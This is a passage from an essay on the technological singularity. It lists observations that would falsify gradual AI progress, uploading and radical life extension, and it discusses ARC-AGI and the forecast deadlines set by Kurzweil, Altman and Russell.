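Advocates of the gradual version can answer the charge that it is unfalsifiable by accepting that some observations would count against it.

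| Observation | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| AI systems improve less each year while developers spend more on chips and research | Reaching superhuman machines by small steps |
| Researchers fully measure the wiring, molecules and activity of many worms and still cannot predict what a new one will do | Reaching uploading through better scans and models |
| Adult death rates keep falling by only 1 or 2 percent a year, long after AI has sped up the design of drugs | Reaching unlimited lifespan through a series of treatments |
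| Capable AI spreads through most firms for a decade and productivity growth stays near 2 percent a year | The expectation that better machines will transform everything else |
| One system goes from below human level to far above it within days | Gradual arrival, though not the singularity itself |

A fast takeoff by Christiano's economic test would count against gradual arrival too.

Single test scores are less useful. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* suggested ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test whether a system can learn new skills without instruction. People generally score close to 100 percent, so a machine that matched them would have made real progress, but it could still be poor at much else that people do.

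Most of the observations in the table also need a deadline, because without one an advocate can always reply that the steps are continuing more slowly than expected. Kurzweil set deadlines of 2029 and 2045. Altman's essay forecasts particular advances in the next few years but gives no date by which the singularity must be complete. Russell noticed the nearest test of Altman's claim. If AI is not doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, it will be much harder to argue that the takeoff had started by June 2025.
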